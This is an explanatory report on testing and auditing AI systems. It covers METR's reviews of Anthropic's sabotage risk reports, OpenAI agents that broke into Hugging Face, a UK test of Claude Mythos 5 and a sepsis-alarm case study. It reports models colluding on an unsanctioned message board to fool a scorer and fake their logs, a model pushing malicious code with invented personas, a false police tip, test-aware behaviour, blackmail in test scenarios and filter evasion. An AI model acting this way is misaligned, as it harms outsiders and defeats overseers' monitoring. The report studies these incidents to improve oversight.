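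Outside assessors might not have done better. With a few days and a list of dangerous capabilities to check, they would probably have approved the update too, because flattery does much of its harm over weeks of conversation.

### What different testers can find

Harm testing usually combines evaluation with red-teaming. An evaluation with a fixed set of questions produces a rate of harmful responses that a company can compare between versions of a system. Red-teamers change their approach as they go. A success proves that a fault exists, but their success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will run into it.

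Internal testers can run an evaluation on every new version. They can also red-team a model with its safeguards switched off, which shows what would happen if someone got past them.

Outside specialists know more about particular dangers. Gomez and colleagues note, for example, that the company Irregular tests what models can do in cyberattacks. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. By that standard, the council's four tests would need at least a welfare adviser, a security specialist, a Somali speaker, a counsellor and someone who understands language models.

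People the system will affect can notice harms that none of these experts would list. A claimant might point out that "contact your local office" is useless advice if the office closed last year, or that she shares a phone with the partner she is trying to leave. The team needs to pay these people for their time and let them see what it changed in response. They can't replace security testers, since most claimants don't know how to hijack a chatbot.

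Government institutes can bring expertise in national security and don't depend on the developer's fees. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described faults that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found in their systems.

CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser on its user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could have controlled the computer it was working on and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the holes within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product, but it found the holes by attacking the version already on the market.

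The UK institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. At Anthropic, government testers found a way to disguise harmful requests so that the filters missed them, and the company redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking only that method.

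These are good examples of outsiders finding faults that developers had missed, and developers fixing them. But the developers chose which faults to describe, so the accounts don't show how many faults the institutes reported in total or how many remain. Government tests can also cause harm. In a UK test of Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, 9 of 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

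### Two rivals test each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies used the ordinary APIs, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed to keep them from blocking the tests. Both published their results on 27 August.

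Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude or o3 to help simulated users with requests such as making drugs or planning attacks. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's own, flattered users to some degree. In artificial scenarios that gave the models a strong motive and a clear opportunity, all the models sometimes tried to blackmail the person in charge.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier than o3 and o4-mini to persuade to ignore their safeguards. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes. Which behaviour is safer depends on the product. If the council's chatbot refuses to answer, the person is sent to a human adviser, but a confident mistake could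 cost them months of benefits.

A rival has the skill to run difficult tests and no reason to hide what it finds. It may have a reason to exaggerate, but in this exchange each company knew that its rival was about to publish results on its models too, which probably restrained their criticism. The comparisons between companies are rough because testers know how to get the best results from their own models. Both companies had also released newer models by the time the results came out. The exchange was therefore more useful for improving the companies' tests than for deciding whether to release a model.

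### METR's review of a sabotage report

An outsider can also examine a developer's whole argument that a model is safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own, against the company's intentions, in ways that could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model might poison the training data of its successors or do deliberately poor safety research. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The models were already on the market, but Anthropic treated the exercise as practice for future obligations. It published the report alongside an internal review and an external one by METR.

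METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work. METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and samples of test data, and gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One assumption was that training had never penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. A model penalised this way may learn to stop mentioning its bad intentions without giving them up.

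When METR first asked, Anthropic said that there had been only negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is probably the best evidence in the exercise for the value of outside review. METR didn't need to run any tests to prompt the revision, because it knew which assumption mattered most and followed up on it.

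METR also wanted to find out whether employees who hadn't seen the company's answers would agree with them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. METR interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. If a quarter of the relevant staff had known that an answer was wrong, interviewing one randomly chosen member of that staff would have missed this three times out of four.

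METR agreed that the risk was low, but it had three significant disagreements with the argument:

- Anthropic said the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad motive might not be complex. The model could do it almost by instinct, without writing anything down.
- The model might recognise when someone was testing it, so its good behaviour in tests was weaker evidence than Anthropic suggested.
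- Anthropic didn't explain how it had judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, mainly of safety research and training data. If the company took no precautions, these might be within reach of current models.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of them before the final version, which listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR was also unimpressed by the experiments in which auditors found faults planted in models. The planted behaviour was so common and surprising that finding it did little to show whether auditors could find subtler problems.

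METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, so Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. METR judged the redactions to Anthropic's own report reasonable. It could not verify some of Anthropic's figures, including estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer models. METR also saw the internal review early on, so the two reviews can't be treated as independent.

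### The reviews of 2026

METR followed a similar process for Claude Opus 4.6 and sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objections were that the model might have recognised that it was being tested, and that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. That evidence came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR didn't think would reliably catch a worrying new ability.

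In answering METR's questions, Anthropic disclosed problems with its own checks. It had used software to scan its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff then did a basic check of those tasks and found nothing especially worrying, so METR downgraded the issue. Anthropic also said that an experiment on whether the model could do suspicious side tasks without attracting attention had been flawed, and that the true score was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, though it also thought undiscovered errors in the company's other experiments were slightly more likely.

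METR (2026) said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it isn't available before a release. Anthropic also revised its report less than three weeks after the first version, so METR had to review both.

Later reviews had very different levels of access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. These agents can do damage even if customers never see them. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but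 did neither.

Outside evaluators' access improved that month. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and was working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data to examine the risks of AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

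METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. As a result, readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. The redactions were small in 2025, when METR had seen much less. Deeper access seems to make a reviewer's opinion better informed while leaving the public more dependent on the reviewer.

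Placing reviewers among a company's employees may also make them less willing to criticise. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo said that documents alone are useless and that auditors mainly need access to people. The company could rotate reviewers every few months to give them access to staff without letting them settle in, though each new reviewer would need time to learn how the company works.

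### What insiders and outsiders both miss

Both kinds of tester struggle with models that behave differently when someone is testing them. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models reasoned at greater length and answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did, so testers can't detect the problem by reading it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

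A large test can reveal much less than its size suggests if the model recognises that it is being tested. Testers normally need about 3,000 conversations to be fairly sure of seeing misbehaviour that occurs in one in 1,000. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, they need about 30,000.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by writing as real users do. The council's invented claimants should make spelling mistakes, leave out important facts and change the subject. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real conversations don't let anyone anticipate a new problem. Samples from real use also come too late to inform the first release, unless the developer starts with a small trial.

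Evaluators have little time to test models before release. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested it on five tasks. This was longer than the week or less that two evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR still described its work as preliminary and didn't try to assess whether the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions. METR (2026) also concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on a single task and on what Anthropic had told it. METR made these observations on 23 September, using an early version of the model, and published them on 9 November.

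Internal teams have more time, but the model they test is often still changing. Gomez and colleagues warn that full audits may be impossible when developers revise a model rapidly before release. They also warn that audits of the model itself delay a launch more than other internal audits do. A developer can save time by preparing the test cases, pass marks and outside testers' accounts before the model is ready.

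Testers can't check for uses they haven't thought of. Residents might paste court letters into the council's chatbot and ask what to do, or ask how a claim would affect their right to stay in the country. Caseworkers might start using it to write rejection letters, which would make an advice tool part of the decision. The council could let a few hundred people use the chatbot however they like while a human adviser follows the conversations, then use what they do to extend the list of harms. The council could also block subjects it hasn't tested.

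A test can also measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI's user trial did. METR (2026) made a similar objection to the argument about automated AI research in an earlier Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate the research, but AI might speed up research to a dangerous degree well before then. Anthropic had also used a survey as evidence, and METR's own research had shown that it is difficult to get accurate answers from surveys of that kind.

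The council's 1,000 invented cases have this weakness too. They test whether the chatbot gets the rules right, but the harm is that someone goes without money they are owed. A correct answer in six dense paragraphs might leave a tired reader believing that she doesn't qualify. To measure the harm more directly, the council could recruit 200 people with little experience of benefits and give each an invented family's papers. It would randomly assign half to use the chatbot and half to use the existing website, then count how many in each group claimed everything the family was entitled to.

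## Finding harms after release and investigating incidents

Once the council's chatbot is in use, the council has evidence that no test could have provided: logs of every question and answer, complaints with names and case numbers, and usage figures that show which subjects people ask about and where they give up. If complaints about one benefit double in the week after an update, staff can put the same questions to the old version and see whether the answers differ.

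But the logs don't show what happens after the conversation ends. A woman wrongly told that she doesn't qualify for a benefit will probably close the window, and she won't complain because she doesn't know the answer was wrong. Suppose the chatbot wrongly turns away 1% of its 200,000 users a year, and one in 50 of those people complains. The council will get 40 complaints about an error that has cost 2,000 people money. It would learn more by having a welfare adviser review a random sample of refusals every month.

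Outsiders are more likely to see what happens afterwards. An advice charity might meet a dozen claimants in a month who all mention the chatbot, and a researcher could compare how many eligible families claim in this city and in a neighbouring one. Outsiders can also open test accounts that differ in one detail, such as the language, and compare the answers. The charity can't tell how common the error is, because it meets only the people who come for help, but the council can count cases in its logs once somebody tells it what to look for.

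Outsiders can also compare companies, which is hard for a developer that rarely sees its rivals' logs. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving AI agents across all the major AI companies.

### From finder to repair

A charity that notices a pattern has to tell someone who can fix it. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argued that AI lags far behind software security in handling such reports. They wanted standard forms for reporting flaws, with rules of engagement for the researchers who look for them. They also wanted companies to run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect researchers from legal action, and they proposed shared infrastructure for passing each report to everyone it affects. Combined with ordinary practice in software security, these proposals would take the charity's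 report through roughly these steps:

1. The charity writes down the date, the version, the exact questions, the answers it got and the answers it should have got. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the charity also gives a count, such as seven wrong answers in 20 tries.
2. It sends the form to an address that the council has published for flaws of any kind, and gets back the name of the person dealing with it.
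3. The supplier's engineers repeat the questions. If they get the same result, they search the logs for other people who received the wrong answer.
4. The council passes the report to anyone else who may have the same fault, such as other councils that use the chatbot and the company whose model it runs on.
5. The supplier repairs the fault, and the charity repeats its test on the new version.
6. The council contacts the people it turned away. The charity publishes its findings after an agreed period, which in software security is often 90 days.

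Today's arrangements probably handle the fourth step worst. Many products run on the same few models, and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Without a shared reporting channel, someone who finds such a trick would have to identify and contact each company separately.

Broad programmes also attract poor reports. If a large developer received 1,000 reports a week and an engineer needed half an hour for each, it would need about 13 full-time staff just to read them. Standard forms would help because software could group the duplicates, but they wouldn't settle disputes over what counts as a flaw, which the developer usually decides.

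### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Those hospitals had the evidence to judge how well it worked, because they knew which patients had developed sepsis.

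Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scoring would give 0.5. In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 stays at its hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. The review combined three outside studies, covering more than 920,000 cases, and the result was 0.65.

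AUROC doesn't tell a hospital how many alerts its nurses will have to answer. For that, the hospital needs to know the alarm's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it catches), its specificity (the share of other patients it leaves alone) and how common sepsis is. At the threshold the Michigan team used for its main results, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%, and about 7% of patients had sepsis. So for every 1,000 patients:

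- 70 have sepsis, of whom the alarm catches 23 and misses 47.
- 930 don't have sepsis, but the alarm goes off for 17% of them, or 158.
- The alarm flags 181 patients in total, about eight for each one who has sepsis.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which tested the alarm in two emergency departments in Houston, cites the same sensitivity from earlier research on admitted patients and says that 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That is also about one in eight. The general formula is:

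patients flagged per true case = 1 + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency) / (sensitivity × frequency)

The number of patients an alarm flags for each true case depends heavily on how common sepsis is. In a hospital where only 2.2% of patients have sepsis, an alarm with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 24 patients for each true case.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several likely reasons why Epic and outside evaluators got such different results. The model used antibiotic orders as a clue. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise after the doctor had recognized the problem. Counting that as a successful prediction makes the model look more useful than it is. Some comparisons also used labels that didn't come from clinical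 criteria, such as billing records, which can show that a patient had sepsis but not when it began. The model's performance also varied between hospitals.

Results also depend on how predictions are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside results for the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. It notes that many researchers judge such a model once per patient, but nurses have to act on each score. When Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second version at Michigan, the result was 0.82 per hospital visit but only 0.75 for whether each score predicted sepsis in the next four hours. A developer could therefore publish an accurate figure that misleads customers about how well individual scores predict sepsis.

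Epic released the second version in 2022, and hospitals can adjust it using records of their own past patients. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 visits at four health systems. For each system they chose the threshold at which the alarm caught 60% of cases. Their figures work out like this per 1,000 patients:

| Health system | Have sepsis | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Patients flagged per true case |
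|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 | 8 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 26 | 112 | 4 |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 35 | 21 | 14 | 58 | 4 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 18 | 11 | 7 | 39 | 5 |

The new version is clearly better. At the same four systems, the old one would have flagged between 7 and 14 patients for each true case if hospitals had set it to catch 60% of cases. This time the developer's results also roughly match those of outside researchers. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92.

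But the table leaves out some of the most urgent cases. Epic advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores for patients who don't yet have a blood count, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting those patients as missed, as a hospital manager surely would, raises Michigan's missed cases from 16 to 34 per 1,000 patients and lowers the share of sepsis cases the alarm caught to 42%.

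One patient can also trigger many alerts. Wong and colleagues counted every alert separately and found that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 of them for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Hospitals also can't simply copy each other's alert thresholds. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold.

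An alarm's accuracy is hard to measure when people already act on it. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if someone had taken cultures and given them antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to do those things can help create the evidence that it was right. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that recorded sepsis rates hadn't changed after the new version was introduced. But all four systems had already used the old alarm, so this comparison can't detect an effect that both versions share.

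The fix has also spread slowly. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results came out, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Two accounts of OpenAI's agents

A serious incident may happen only once, and the company that caused it often holds nearly all the evidence. Sepsis researchers, by contrast, can repeat each other's work because hospitals keep seeing patients.

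In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that month that the agents had acted on their own, to steal solutions to the test. Two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack.

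The two accounts differ on the motive. The investigators read the agents' reasoning and found that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it or tamper with it. Some agents wanted solutions, so OpenAI's explanation was partly right. But a company that accepted that explanation might lock away the answers and consider the problem solved, while agents that wanted to fool the scorer would still have a reason to attack it and its records.

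The investigators had unusually good access. Three of them worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the full report. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and arranged conversations with staff. They took no payment, and they said OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

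The scope was much narrower. Under the agreement with OpenAI, the investigators could examine how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but not whether the safeguards had worked, how far the break-in went or whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. But OpenAI has said that agents had been using such message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, so the events lasted at least six weeks.

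OpenAI's report drew partly on their work. They didn't see the report before publication or check its claims, though a reader could easily assume they had.

The transcripts were open to some doubt because the agents had been trying to falsify them. More than 7% contained output that an agent had deliberately faked. The investigators found no case in which an agent had managed to edit the original records. All the fakes they saw were easy to notice, but they would have been more likely to miss skilful ones. A company could make such investigations more reliable by copying its logs in real time to a system that no agent can access.

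METR has since called for companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, The Decoder reported. It wants investigators to ask what motives lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. Ideally, METR would have independent researchers carry out the investigations, or at least review them, and it says these researchers should help decide which dates the investigations cover.

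### Two reports on one British test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was the outside assessor in the July test of Claude Mythos 5, but it had also let the test go wrong. While trying to solve a hacking exercise, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's August *Incident Report* says the institute found no real-world harm.

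In that report, the institute is fairly candid about its own part. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. They hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, although in others it misbehaved even when it had the information it needed.

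On 23 October the institute and Anthropic each published a study of the model's behaviour. A flawed test design would reflect better on Anthropic, while the institute had an interest in the design looking sound. A few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, and the two groups shared their findings as they worked, so the studies aren't fully independent. Unlike Anthropic, the institute doesn't know how the model was trained, and it calls its evidence for blaming training that favours finishing the task "relatively indirect".

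Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise what Mythos 5 writes while it works. The Record reported that at one point the smaller model interrupted its summary, produced a statement that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering, and then resumed. Access to the full reasoning mattered here because an investigator with only the summaries would have missed part of the most incriminating section of the record.

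*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute replayed the incident in a simulation. The researchers added more and more evidence to the notes the model keeps on its progress that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether attacking would harm someone, but it still attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When the notes also included an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

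These results make it difficult to blame the test conditions alone. The institute thinks the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", because its bad arguments always favoured carrying on. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. Anthropic had reported a similar result in September from a separate incident. When it edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Two organisations reached similar conclusions from different incidents, which is stronger evidence than either report alone.

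Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree on whether later models behaved better because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. In the institute's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute this to better training, because the later Claude models suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

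More simulations of the same kind are unlikely to settle the question. Counting each model's unsanctioned actions per million tasks in ordinary work would help. Anthropic could do this with its own logs. The institute has no such data, but it can compare companies more easily than Anthropic can. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. It also usually stated that the results from its tools were fake, so nobody can be sure it would do the same outside a simulation.

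The institute is sharing the transcripts with METR for a third review. That seems wise, since METR neither built the model nor ran the test.

### How quickly a company notices

Logs help only if someone searches them properly. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Gathering files for an outside review by METR led staff to those transcripts in August, and they found a fourth incident, from January, before METR had read the files.

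Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good news, but four incidents are a small test of the search. A method that catches only half of all such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may be more like one another than like any incidents the search missed.

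On 9 October Anthropic published a review of milder cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the impact was minimal and that it had notified each agency involved. It left out the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so its assessment of the impact is hard for outsiders to check.

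In one publicly known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the tip had been marked as spam, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Their criticism was reasonable, because the harm a false tip can do depends on what detectives do with it in the first few days. Anthropic's monitoring found one form among a huge number of transcripts, but too late to have prevented a wasted investigation if detectives had pursued the tip.

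The British institute reacted much faster once it had an alert. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But the unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July. The institute had no system to monitor the test as it ran, though it is now introducing one, so the alert came from general network monitoring.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar change at Anthropic, a classifier that checks for models aggressively probing a test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It probably wouldn't have stopped the police tip if the model was supposed to be online, since filling in a form isn't an escape. To prevent that, the company would need a rule about which websites a model may send anything to.

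Monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning can also be misled by that reasoning. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in the company's own incident, because the model had written down an invalid justification for its actions. The British alert came from network traffic, which looked suspicious regardless of what the model had written. Companies can run both kinds of monitor, but they also need a way for outsiders to reach them quickly. In the British test, a maintainer had rejected the malicious code without help from the people running the model, and might have been able to warn them before their own alert.

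## Reporting the findings and judging a report

An assessor who finds a fault has to describe it well enough for the developer to fix it and a customer to decide how much it matters. There is little agreement on how to do this. People who spoke to Kim and colleagues said their organisations, and sometimes individual teams, made up their own standards for checking AI and mostly kept them private. Kim and colleagues designed a standard process that runs from the first interview to a finished report, and tried it on two real systems.

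### From interviews to a rating

The assessor starts by finding the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and those the system affects. A responsibility matrix shows how involved each role is in each stage of the work, from choosing a problem to monitoring the finished system. The assessor uses it to decide whom to ask about what. For example, the assessor asks leaders about their plan for a data breach and asks developers how they handled missing values. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents.

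The assessor then grades the system with a maturity matrix, which describes good and bad practice on 41 topics such as data sharing and monitoring. Each topic gets two grades from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"), one for the process people followed and one for the result. The assessor uses interviews as evidence of the process and files as evidence of the result.

The assessor can use the criteria for the next grade up as recommendations, with little change. Suppose the city council had thought about how to respond if its benefits chatbot harmed someone, but not about switching it off. Its process would get a 2, and the assessor would recommend a plan for switching the chatbot off, going back to an earlier version or overriding its advice in the most likely and most damaging situations.

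The report rates the whole system and each of five stages on another four-point scale:

1. The assessor didn't get enough access.
2. The system fell short of baseline expectations.
3. It met those expectations but not best practice.
4. It met best practice.

The worst stage sets the overall rating, and a single topic that the assessor can't grade lowers its stage's rating to 1. A company therefore can't raise its rating by hiding a bad file. But one mistaken grade can decide the result. If an assessor had a 1% chance of wrongly marking each of the 82 grades as "lagging", an excellent system would have about a 56% chance of being rated 2. Readers should look at the full table of grades, which the report template includes.

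### Two pilots and six experts

The first pilot looked at a tool for tagging business documents in a large private firm, which had already shut the tool down. The researchers interviewed four employees. One, a leader, said the business had been keen to show that it was doing something with AI, and it had pushed ahead with little evidence that the project was feasible. The project team hadn't consulted the intended users properly, and a designer said nobody had asked for what they built. The tool did badly in testing, and the firm never deployed it.

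The second pilot examined a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing. Seven people gave interviews. One staff member who used the tool wanted to know how it later affected people, but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and the same staff member struggled to answer questions about work done long before. Kim and colleagues' main recommendation from the two pilots is to start assurance before anyone builds anything, when the project is easy to stop and people still remember the reasons for their decisions.

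These are real problems, but the interviewees already knew about them, and a frank talk with a manager might also have revealed them. The researchers didn't collect data, performance figures or documentation for either system, so we can learn very little from the pilots about the half of the matrix that grades results. An assessor with only this evidence would have to give both systems the lowest rating. They also didn't interview anyone who needed housing. The staff member who had struggled with the questions doubted that people in that position would understand them at all.

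The six experts came from finance, the car industry and a nonprofit, and the researchers recruited them through their own contacts and further introductions. They mostly found the process comprehensive and easy to learn, but they had only seen a ten-minute presentation and hadn't used the process themselves. Three expected mistakes, partly because assessors would judge the same evidence differently. One expert thought the process was too general, and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well, which is a serious limit for anyone assessing a chatbot. A third expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance.

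Kim and colleagues describe this as early testing, and say that measuring the effect on AI systems would take a randomised study over several years. A cheaper first step would be for two teams to assess one system separately and compare their 82 grades. Kim and colleagues also disclose that PricewaterhouseCoopers, which sells assurance, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the work.

### What a report should contain

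The template covers the system, the date, the interviewees, the files, the ratings and the recommendations. It has no heading for who paid, what the company disputes or when the conclusions expire. It also introduces its ratings with "in our opinion", the wording accountants use for reasonable assurance, but doesn't state a level of assurance.

A fuller report on the claim about medical records might look like this, with invented details:

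| Item | Full report | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Our training data contains no medical records", with the agreed definition of a record | The same |
| Version | The dataset of 3 March, with its hash | The same |
| Dates of the work | 10 March to 30 April | The same |
| Evidence seen | Every folder searched, the filter's code and the source log | The kinds of evidence |
| Evidence withheld | 2% of the files, which a named vendor won't show to outsiders | The 2%, without the vendor's name |
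| Methods | The search software, its settings and the 50 planted records, of which it found 46 | A short description and the 46 out of 50 |
| Level of assurance | Reasonable for the files searched, none for the rest | The same |
| Findings | 230 real records and their locations, with about 20 more probably missed | The numbers only |
| Disagreements | The developer says 40 of the records are textbook examples; the assessor replies | The same |
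| Payment and ties | A fixed fee of $150,000 from the developer, and two earlier contracts | The same |
| Expiry | When the developer adds data or changes the filter, or after 12 months | The same |

The claim is false even if the developer is right about the 40 textbook examples, and the summary has to say so plainly.

Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other readers would get a summary or a redacted copy. The company has good reasons to remove file locations, patients' details and anything that would help a thief. But if the summary left out the vendor's files, a customer would assume the search had covered everything. The assessor should either write the summary or confirm in it that the company's cuts don't change the conclusion. A customer with a lot at stake can ask to read the full report under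 a confidentiality agreement.

### Four errors of scope

A report can be accurate about everything the assessor examined and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

One mistake is to judge a company by a single product. Large developers also have research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions. An assessor might correctly report that a company's public chatbot won't reveal home addresses, even though the company also supplies a debt collector with a version that provides them.

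Another error is to ignore later changes. A company can alter a product's behaviour without touching the model, by changing its instructions, its filters or the sources it searches. The council's chatbot could pass every test in March, then start refusing eligible people in April because the supplier had connected it to an old list of benefit rules. The same error occurs if the supplier gives the assessor a test version with different settings from the one residents use.

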